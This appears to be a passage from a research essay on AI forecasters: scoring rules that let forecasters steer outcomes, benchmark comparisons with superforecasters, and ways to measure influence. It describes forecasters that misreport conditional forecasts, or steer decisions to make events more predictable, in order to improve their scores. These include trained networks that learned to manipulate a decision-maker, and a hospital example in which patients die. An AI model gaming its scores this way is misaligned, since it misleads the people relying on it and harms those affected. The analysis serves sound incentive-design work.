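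This removes the forecaster's influence over each answer, but the forecaster can still influence which action people take. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster who gives a single number and wants the lowest expected Brier score will say exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die, for an expected score of 0.13. With any higher forecast, the patients would get extra care and most would survive, but the forecaster would look badly wrong, with an expected score above 0.4.

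Suppose the hospital asks for forecasts both with and without extra care. If the forecaster answers honestly, the patients get extra care and the expected score is 0.16. If it says 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care. The 90% forecast then proves accurate, and the expected score improves to 0.09. The 95% figure is false, but nobody tests it, so the forecaster's visible record shows no error.

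Hudson reports that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule treating all outcomes alike can keep a single forecaster honest if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. The decision-maker could restore honesty by sometimes choosing at random among all the options, so that every forecast had some chance of being tested. In this case, that would mean withholding care from patients who need it.

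Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. The expected Brier score is the sum of a forecaster's error and the unpredictability of the event. The unpredictability is the same for everyone forecasting that event, so subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels it. Neither forecaster then gains by steering the hospital toward the more predictable option.

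The hospital also has to follow the more favorable forecast for each option. If both forecasters claim that extra care leads to a 95% death rate, either one can switch to the true 20%. The hospital will then provide the care, and the honest forecaster will outscore the other by about 0.56. Hudson proves that the decision-maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this. The right incentives are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

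Competition without conditional forecasts is less reliable. Suppose the bank's base probability of failure is 30%, an influential forecaster says 0%, and an honest rival without influence says 30%. At α = 0.4, the probability of failure falls to 18%, and the rival wins with an expected score of 0.162 against 0.180, where lower is better. At α = 0.6, it falls to 12%, which is closer to 0% than to 30%, so the influential forecaster wins. In the drift model, a forecaster with an α above one half can beat an honest rival by moving the event's probability toward its own forecast.

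Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained without the relative score learned to influence the decision-maker's choice. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks trained on the relative score kept getting more accurate. Relative scoring also removed manipulative behavior from already trained networks, and one version did so faster than training that only removed the reward for manipulation.

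The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. So the hospital needs a second forecaster that also knows the effects of extra care. If only one system is that good, no rival can profit by correcting it. Two similar AI models would satisfy the assumption more easily, but they also tend to make the same mistakes, and competition gives neither an incentive to correct a mistake they share.

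Boeken and colleagues propose a way to remove the unpredictable part of the score without a rival. If a forecaster gives the same forecast q for n similar events, and a share s of them happen, the estimated error is

(q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for the chance difference between s and the true probability. Suppose the steering forecaster says 0% for fifty banks and nine of them fail. Its estimated error is about 0.03. An honest forecaster who said 30% would have an average estimated error of zero over many such groups of banks. Steering would no longer improve the score, and honesty would be the best policy at any α below 1. But the method needs the same forecast for at least two similar events, so it doesn't work for a single treaty or election.

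Taking unpredictability out of the score stops a forecaster from improving its score by making events more predictable, but it also removes the penalty for making events look less predictable than they are. The hotels' forecaster said 50% on days when storms came half the time and 0% on days when they never came. If the town grouped the days by forecast and applied this method, the estimated error would average zero, the same as for an honest forecaster, even though their ordinary Brier scores differed.

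Chan also suggests auditing human forecasters and fining them for misreporting their beliefs. Adding fines to the Brier score would reduce misreporting but not eliminate it. At α = 0.3, an expected fine equal to the square of the misreport would move the best report on the bank from 15% to about 26%, still short of the true 30%. Paying a flat salary instead, with the same fines, would restore honesty because only the fine would depend on the forecast. An auditor might be able to subpoena a financial firm's documents to learn what it believed, but Chan sees no clear way to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

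The town's best protection is a second forecaster who also knows which days are stormy and has no deal with the hotels. Failing that, it could tie its forecaster's pay to the town's losses. Boeken and colleagues show that such payments make the forecaster and the decision-maker prefer the same action. But the town would have to price every outcome, which Hudson points out is often difficult, and outbid the hotels.

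## How accurate AI forecasters are, and what the benchmarks count

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as accurately as the best humans, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from two benchmarks, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval. If readers follow forecasters with good track records, these results should make AI forecasters influential. But an AI system can earn most of a good score by copying a public market price, and such a forecast gives no new information to people who already know the price.

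### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so that no model can pass from memory. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and releases a new round every two weeks, now with 500 questions. Half are dataset questions and half are market questions, and the two halves count equally. Software generates the dataset questions from public statistics. One example asks whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in the month before a given date. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and one asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

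For each market question, entrants see the probability given by the market or, on sites without trading, by the crowd. That probability is about ten days old by the time their forecasts are due.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. On market questions, the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the due date. Suppose the market gives an event a 30% chance, a forecaster gives it 20%, and it doesn't happen. The market scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.04, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.05 (lower is better). If the event does happen, the market scores 0.49 and the forecaster 0.64, for an adjusted score of +0.15. Someone who always submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero.

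Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. This is like comparing two tennis players who have never met by their results against opponents they share.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) made the Brier Index the leaderboard's main measure. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

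A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because rankings based on fewer resolved questions are unreliable. A preliminary leaderboard shows results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions.

The human baseline comes from a single exercise in July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters shared 200 questions. The leaderboard uses their median forecasts. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*).

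### From a clear gap to a near tie

In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat all 17 language models that Karger and colleagues tested. The best models were only about as accurate as the median of a group of ordinary people. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Nate Silver had recently guessed that this would take 10 to 15 years.

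Outside developers then began to enter their own systems. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the gap at 0.017 in early 2026. Two outside entries, from xAI and the startup Cassi, were tied for second place. xAI let its Grok model search the web and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models.

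In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them and the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. With only 57 human market questions, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. The institute says its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

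Metaculus compares AI systems, or bots, with people who answer the same questions at about the same time. It selects ten Pro forecasters based on their records on the site and hides their forecasts from the bots. It then picks the ten best bots by their scores on a separate set of questions and compares the two teams' combined forecasts. In spring 2026 the teams had 99 questions in common.

When a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bots' head-to-head score is

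100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

The table combines results from Metaculus with those in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. A negative average score means the Pros typically gave a higher probability to what happened. The last column converts each average score into a single forecast of an event that happened.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast if the Pros said 60% |
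|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.94). The best individuals were still human, but only four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, compared with nine in the spring. The near tie also holds only for the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

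Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. That projection seems to have been for single models with a standard prompt, so the custom-built bots' progress doesn't show it was wrong.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is open to humans and AI systems, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The humans who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best, so the Pro tournaments are stronger evidence.

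### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment disputes the July announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, but in the exercise that produced that score they worked largely alone and hardly updated.

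The Metaculus tournaments avoid much of this problem. The Pros make new forecasts each season and can see and discuss one another's, yet they have no clear lead over the AI forecasters. In July, Good Judgment could cite the Pros as leading "by a large margin", but results published since show a near tie. Good Judgment's own forecasters are a different group and might do better.

Because the superforecaster baseline is frozen, no current AI system has answered the superforecasters' questions. On market questions, the comparison therefore depends on how far each side beat the market in its own time. Today's entrants face a harder standard than the superforecasters did if markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in them, but the comparison favors AI if markets have become less accurate. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had been given questions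 on which the market is easier to beat, and found that correcting for this changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

Repeated entries also raise the chance that some system will beat the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's survey response warning that with enough attempts, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose 100 systems are all worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 2% chance of looking better through luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Similar models tend to be lucky on the same questions, so the real figure would be lower. Metaculus avoids the problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and testing it on another.

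Early results have been unstable. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, 17 entries on that leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters. The institute says its analysis suggests that these early rankings are robust, but the preliminary leaderboard leaves out market questions, which usually require more judgment about unusual events.

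One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results objected that the comparison favored humans, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than an individual. This objection mattered more when the leading entry was GPT-4.5 alone than it does for Cassi's system, which is a kind of crowd.

Changes in the published scores can also be misleading. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Before calculating the index, the leaderboard adds the market's average Brier score back to each adjusted score. That average rose by 37% as harder questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. Cassi's 76.6 in August can therefore be compared with the superforecasters' 75.6 on the same day, but not with their 80.3 in April.

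The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects the same faults in the new round if the design doesn't change.

### Accuracy and information beyond the price

A model that copies market prices can score about as well as a good forecaster. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least one judged a price of 36% to be about right.

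Dominus calculated that someone who submitted every market price as shown would score 70.9 on the market index. The institute's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they typically scored 68.1, still lower than if they had copied it exactly.

Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came close. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it already topped the same leaderboard.

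The test is also stricter than Dominus describes. He presents it as a comparison with the price that entrants saw, but the adjusted scores use the due-date price, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084). A system could improve on the price it saw and still fail the test. But the newer price is the right standard for judging whether a forecast gives readers new information, because they can look up that price themselves.

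Other comparisons have had similar results. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested four AI systems against a simple program that repeats the market price on market questions and uses historical frequencies on dataset questions. None of the four significantly beat the market price. The best system, Murphy's own, was 2.3 index points ahead on 200 market questions, which is within the margin of error. On dataset questions, where there was no price to copy, it led the program by a clear 4.5 points.

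The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the AI only matched the market and that, according to the AI's own explanations, it relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by putting the probability of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. But a market at 92% has a Brier score of only 0.006 when the cut happens, so this success by itself is very weak evidence of greater accuracy.

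A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still know something that the market doesn't. Suppose the market typically misses the true probability by 5 points and an AI misses it by 8. The best weight to give the AI when mixing the two is

(m² − rma) / (m² + a² − 2rma),

where m and a are the typical errors of the market and the AI, and r is the correlation between those errors. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.28, and the mixture typically misses by 4.2 points, which beats the market alone. If the correlation is 0.625, the best weight is zero. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, so its score can't tell readers whether to listen to it once they know the price.

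Some systems pass this test. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) at the investment firm Bridgewater tested their system on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar gain in markets on whether company executives will say particular words when they present their results. But *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) estimates that leading models added almost nothing to the price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added far more in the one round with published human forecasts.

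This information affects a forecaster's influence more than the score does. Suppose a market gives a merger a 60% chance, and an AI with an excellent record also says 60%. One investor hasn't seen the market and thinks the chance is 20%. Another has seen it and agrees. Both give the AI's forecast a weight of 0.4. The first investor moves by 0.4 × (60 − 20) = 16 points, to 36%. The second doesn't move, since 0.4 × (60 − 60) = 0. If the AI had said 75% instead, the second investor would have moved by 6 points.

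Even a highly credible AI that copies the market price won't change the beliefs of people who already accept that price. It can still have influence by telling the price to people who would never look it up. A trader who pushed the price up would then also raise the probability estimates of everyone who followed the AI.

### What the scores leave out

A benchmark score doesn't depend on how many people read the forecasts. AI forecasts have few customers so far, but some of them have power over outcomes. A founder of Preseen says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy. Some of Mantic's customers use its forecasts in trading decisions, and the company has also worked for the British government.

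A high average score also doesn't show that a system is accurate on the questions its readers care about. Alur and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks include questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which matter little to policymakers or investors. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment says that most of its clients need probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values. These clients may also need help working out what to ask.

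In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, Scott Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. That summer, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one.

The long-range accuracy of AI forecasters is mostly unknown. ForecastBench asks about dates up to ten years away, but most of its questions that have resolved so far are short-range, and FutureEval's questions resolve within months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks humans still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

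The benchmarks also provide little evidence about events that forecasts can influence. An AI's forecast of riots in the Philippines, seen by a few researchers, won't change how many riots there are. But in the markets on executives' words, an executive who saw a forecast could choose to say the word or avoid it. *Forecasting Future Language* used past data and did not study this effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found them significantly less accurate than on ordinary questions, according to Alexander. Good scores on ordinary questions therefore don't show that an AI can anticipate the effects of its own forecasts. The institute is preparing a new test, which uses the strategy game Freeciv for questions about cause and effect because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes as a result.

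### A ceiling on accuracy

Even a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would not get a perfect score, because the events are partly unpredictable. If the best humans are already close to the best achievable score on world events, AI systems will soon stop improving at forecasting them.

Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks this is likely. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on films' box office takings. Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at 70%. He argues that sport is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's Pros, who mostly answer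 geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13.

Alexander then estimates by analogy how much forecasts can still improve. He imagines that a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give on average. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would give 54%. If forecasting is like chess, where programs kept getting better long after they first beat the world champion in 1997, it would give 62%. He admits that the arithmetic is rough, and forecasting may resemble neither case. But it suggests that even an outstanding AI would move readers by only 4 to 12 points on average if they trusted it completely and already knew the market price. Readers who didn't know the price could move much further.

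The limit also assumes that forecasts don't affect events, but an influential forecaster can improve its score by making events more predictable. If a widely read AI forecaster ever did much better than seemed possible on bank failures or elections, its readers would have to consider whether it was predicting those events or causing them.

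## Which measurements track the power to steer

Accuracy and persuasiveness are both easier to test than the power to steer, so either would be useful if it could serve as a proxy. A good proxy should rise with a system's steering power, rank systems correctly, and give warning before anyone uses the power.

AI companies want something similar from the tests in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and describe how the companies will respond to them. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds alert thresholds meant to flag a model that may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment.

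A measure can rise alongside steering power by coincidence. AI systems have become more accurate, more persuasive and more widely used since 2024, so any of these measures would have risen as their influence grew. It is harder to rank systems that exist at the same time, because the most accurate one may have hardly any readers. Audience figures are better for ranking but give little warning, since a system with millions of readers can already steer them.

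### What each test covers

The influence coefficient α is reach × weight of advice × response, and a forecasting benchmark measures none of the three. Inferring influence from a high score means assuming that readers hear about the score, understand it, and expect the system to do as well on the question in front of them. In Kovach's study, participants who saw an AI's success rates in every round followed it no more than people who didn't see them.

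A persuasion evaluation comes closer to measuring the power to steer, because how far people shift their views is roughly a weight of advice. But participants usually know nothing about the system's past accuracy, so the result leaves out whatever a track record would add. Researchers also pay participants to read the messages, so reach is 100% in the experiment even if few people would read them otherwise.

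| Measurement | Reach | Weight of advice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting benchmark | Missed | Assumed to follow from accuracy | Missed |
| Persuasion evaluation | Fixed at 100% | Measured, for a source without a record | Missed |
| Audience figures | Measured roughly | Missed | Missed |

A measurement of persuasive power may apply only to the subject tested. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told AI models to manipulate people's choices about simulated investments, dietary supplements and other matters. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, and the models were least effective on health. A ranking of chatbots by how well they persuade people about immigration policy may therefore be a poor guide to which one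 could shift people's expectations about interest rates.

Response depends mostly on the event, so no test of an AI system alone can measure it.

### A worked comparison

The table uses invented numbers to compare four AI forecasters predicting whether a bank will fail. The bank has a 30% base probability of failure and a response of 0.8, so each one-point rise in depositors' average estimate raises the probability of failure by 0.8 points. The last column shows what happens if each forecaster announces an 80% chance of failure to depositors whose initial estimate is 30%.

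| Forecaster | Reach | Weight | α | Rise in the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top benchmark score, little known | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.2 points |
| Average score, inside a popular assistant | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 6 points |
| Same assistant, more persuasive text | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.144 | 7.2 points |
| Same assistant, earned track record | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 12 points |

A benchmark would rank the little-known system first, although the average assistant has 25 times its influence. A persuasion evaluation would correctly rank the assistant with more persuasive text above the original. But if participants didn't know about the earned record, the evaluation would give the assistant with that record the same score as the original, although it has twice the original's influence.

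The value chosen for response doesn't affect this order, because it multiplies every row equally. The gap between the little-known system and the popular assistant also remains when the other numbers change a lot. To match the average assistant, the little-known system would have to reach 25% of depositors, or 15% if they believed it completely. Weight can't normally exceed 1, so more trust or better arguments can increase the influence of an assistant with a weight of 0.3 by a factor of about three at most, while audience sizes can differ by a factor of thousands.

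No single ranking of systems by influence can hold for every event, because the order can change when an event depends on fewer people. Suppose 200 officials make a decision, and 150 of them subscribe to the little-known system. Its reach for that event is 0.75 and its α is 0.36. If half the officials use the average assistant, the little-known system's α is three times the assistant's.

The advantage of a track record over better text is much less certain, because the example assumes that a record doubles the weight while better text adds a fifth. In one experiment, an accurate record more than doubled an adviser's weight among Önkal's students, but it added only about 0.09 among professionals. The smaller gain would give the assistant a weight of 0.39, barely above the 0.36 for better text. Conversation might raise the weight more than better text does. GPT-4o moved people about 50% further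 in conversation than with a single message, and a similar gain here would bring the weight to about 0.44.

Readers also have to know about the record. If a share s of them do, and the rest give the assistant a weight of 0.3, the average weight is 0.3 + 0.3s. This exceeds 0.36 only if more than a fifth of readers know about the record.

### Replies from each side

Supporters of persuasion evaluations can point to events that nobody has a track record of forecasting, such as a treaty to slow down AI, which would be the first of its kind. A new AI system has no track record at all, yet chatbots without one have changed people's political opinions within minutes.

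Many readers will never look up a forecaster's track record. Alexander complains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that smart people on Twitter voice false opinions every day that they could correct by quickly asking an AI. Some of them are building or investing in that same AI. People who don't ask an AI are unlikely to check its Brier score.

The best counterargument is that readers can learn how accurate a system is without looking anything up. Someone who asks the same assistant about trains and football every week will notice some of its mistakes and may trust it less, as Liu's quiz takers did after noticing Claude's mistakes. Editors and fund managers can also check records on behalf of others. If an editor picks an AI forecaster for its scores, those scores increase its reach among people who have never seen them.

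A reputation may also influence people for longer than an argument does, since the effect of the AI's arguments in the debater experiments had mostly faded within ten months. Alexander thinks people might come to rely on AI systems' judgment over many years if the systems made some really good calls.

These replies support track records better than benchmarks. People's everyday experience with an assistant mostly involves questions unlike those on ForecastBench, and an editor may choose a system for its price rather than its benchmark score.

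Benchmarks are more useful as an early warning, because a system has to be accurate before it can honestly earn a reputation for accuracy. Alexander says little protects forecasting startups from competition, and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude could offer the same feature. If a popular assistant took over the little-known system in the table, along with its reputation, α would rise from 0.005 to 0.24 while the system's benchmark score stayed the same. People who had followed the scores would have known this could happen, but not when.

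### Whether AI has to outperform people

Another possible yardstick is human performance. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think both tasks have a high irreducible error, which nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that people are already close to that limit.

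Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize persuasion tests in which participants have little to lose. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, researchers asked some people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and gave others the chance to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Such tests don't necessarily show whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their own predictions need to be more precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration and limited patience.

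The response *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That was premature for forecasting, since the best AI systems and the best humans were still roughly tied in the summer of 2026. Alexander says he has thought about the forecasting prediction longer than any other in the essay without finding a decisive refutation. He expects a decisive answer by mid-2028, and thinks people should worry that if AI far surpasses humans at forecasting, it will do the same in persuasion.

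He doubts that people are already near the limit. On the scale he uses in Astral Codex Ten, professional forecasters score about 35, while Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He also suggests that a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might be almost fully predictable to someone who understood AI and economics well enough. Samotsvety's success is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it seems, because their comparison was already between AI and teams of trained humans.

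AI has been more persuasive than elite debaters and professional fundraisers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to both results, because participants gave up nothing by changing an opinion, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus. Liu's quiz comes closer to answering the objection, because participants who followed Claude's wrong advice missed out on money. But they didn't know that they were acting against their own interests.

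Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right on both counts, AI could still have a lot of influence. The average assistant in the table moves the probability of a bank failure by 6 points without outperforming anyone. It can do this because it talks to half of the bank's depositors in an afternoon, which a human forecaster with the same accuracy and arguments could not do.

### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

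In a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, alongside cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion from the version of April 15, 2025, after deciding that it didn't meet the criteria. That version covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will handle the risk through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics singled out the removal, according to Fortune (2025).

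OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four risks. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. If so, the company would have little warning of a model's ability to manipulate people before releasing it.

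Google DeepMind added persuasion as OpenAI was dropping it. In September 2025 it introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The 2026 version still calls the level exploratory and recommends against costly security measures because the harm would develop slowly and society has other defenses.

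These evaluations have struggled to rank even two generations of the same model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in Google's tests. The margins of error were too wide for Google to establish a difference.

Kowal and colleagues measured how willing models were to persuade, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request to argue for clearly harmful acts such as physical violence, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 10% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate fell from about 90% to 25% when the researchers switched it from low to high reasoning. Willingness matters for misuse, but a model that refuses all such requests could still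 steer people by publishing a probability.

Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's frameworks list forecasting as a capability to track. An influential forecaster might also fall outside their definitions of manipulation. OpenAI's definition refers to the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which doesn't obviously cover an AI that picks, from two forecasts about a bank that would each prove accurate if published, the one with the worse outcome. Google DeepMind's definition refers to interactions with the model, but many people would see an AI's forecast in the news.

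Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would have to judge whether forecasting creates a new danger. A forecast that set off runs on several large banks could plausibly lead quickly to hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. But the framework excludes outcomes people could already have caused with the tools available in 2021, and the run on IndyMac, which followed a senator's letter, suggests that bank runs are among them. The best argument for including forecasting is that the framework also counts a familiar harm as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale or at a lower cost.

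### Measuring influence directly

Researchers could measure α itself by publishing a random half of a system's forecasts and withholding the rest until the events are over. Then

α = (event rate when published − event rate when withheld) / (average forecast − event rate when withheld).

If a system gives each of many similar banks an 80% chance of failure, and 36% fail when it publishes the forecast but 30% fail when it doesn't, publishing closes 6 of the 50 points between 30% and 80%, so α is 0.12. This method captures reach, weight and response together. But an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require nearly 1,000 banks in each group. The method is more realistic for frequent events, such as house sales. Zillow, for example, could hide its estimates for a random sample of homes.

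The formula fails if the forecasts are accurate. If the base probability is 30% and the forecaster publishes 30%, publication doesn't change the probability in the drift model, however much a different forecast would have shifted it. Researchers could get around this by randomly raising some published forecasts by 5 points and lowering others by 5. At an α of 0.12, the two groups' event rates would differ by only 1.2 points, so the experiment would need about 23,000 events in each group. The researchers would also be publishing forecasts they had deliberately made less accurate.

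Events can also affect one another. If a published forecast causes a run on one bank, the run may frighten depositors at another bank whose forecast the researchers withheld. This would bring the two groups' failure rates closer together and make the estimate of α too low. If other AI systems publish similar forecasts, withholding one system's forecasts measures only the influence they add to that of the others.

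Randomizing which readers see an AI's forecasts would be cheaper. A browser extension like the one that rearranged search results could hide them from some users, and researchers could compare what the two groups believe and do. That would give good estimates of weight of advice and of the effect on each person's behavior. Researchers would still have to work out separately how that behavior affects the forecasted event.

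Withheld forecasts can also show whether a forecaster owes its good record to steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a predictive model's error after release into the error it would have had if its release had changed nothing, which reflects learning, and the change in error that its release causes, which reflects steering. For example, a forecaster with an α of 0.4 that says 0% for banks with a 30% base probability of failure has an expected Brier score of 0.30 on withheld forecasts and 0.18 on published ones. An honest forecaster with the same influence scores 0.21 on both. The steering forecaster therefore scores better than the honest one on published forecasts and much worse on withheld ones.

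This comparison would not catch the hotels' storm forecaster, because storms are equally likely whether or not anybody reads the forecast. The town would have to notice that it was evacuating twice as often as storms came.

Weight of advice is easier to track over time, and Anthropic's 2024 study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* offers a template. It compared three generations of Claude. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and then rated their agreement again. The claims covered 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as the ethics of space exploration. Each new generation was more persuasive than the last, and Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as those by human writers, who were not experts in persuasion.

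Anthropic did not test conversations, lasting effects or actions. It tried replacing the participants with AI models, but the models' ratings did not correlate well with people's, so this kind of tracking needs new participants each time.

To adapt the method to forecasting, researchers would ask readers for a probability, show them the system's forecast, and ask again. Only some readers would see the system's track record. Attitudes to AI may change between one model and the next, so every round should include the same forecasts from an older source for comparison. If the weight that readers give the system's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4, about 700 readers per model would be enough to detect a rise in the average weight from 0.30 to 0.36.

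### When experiments stop being harmless

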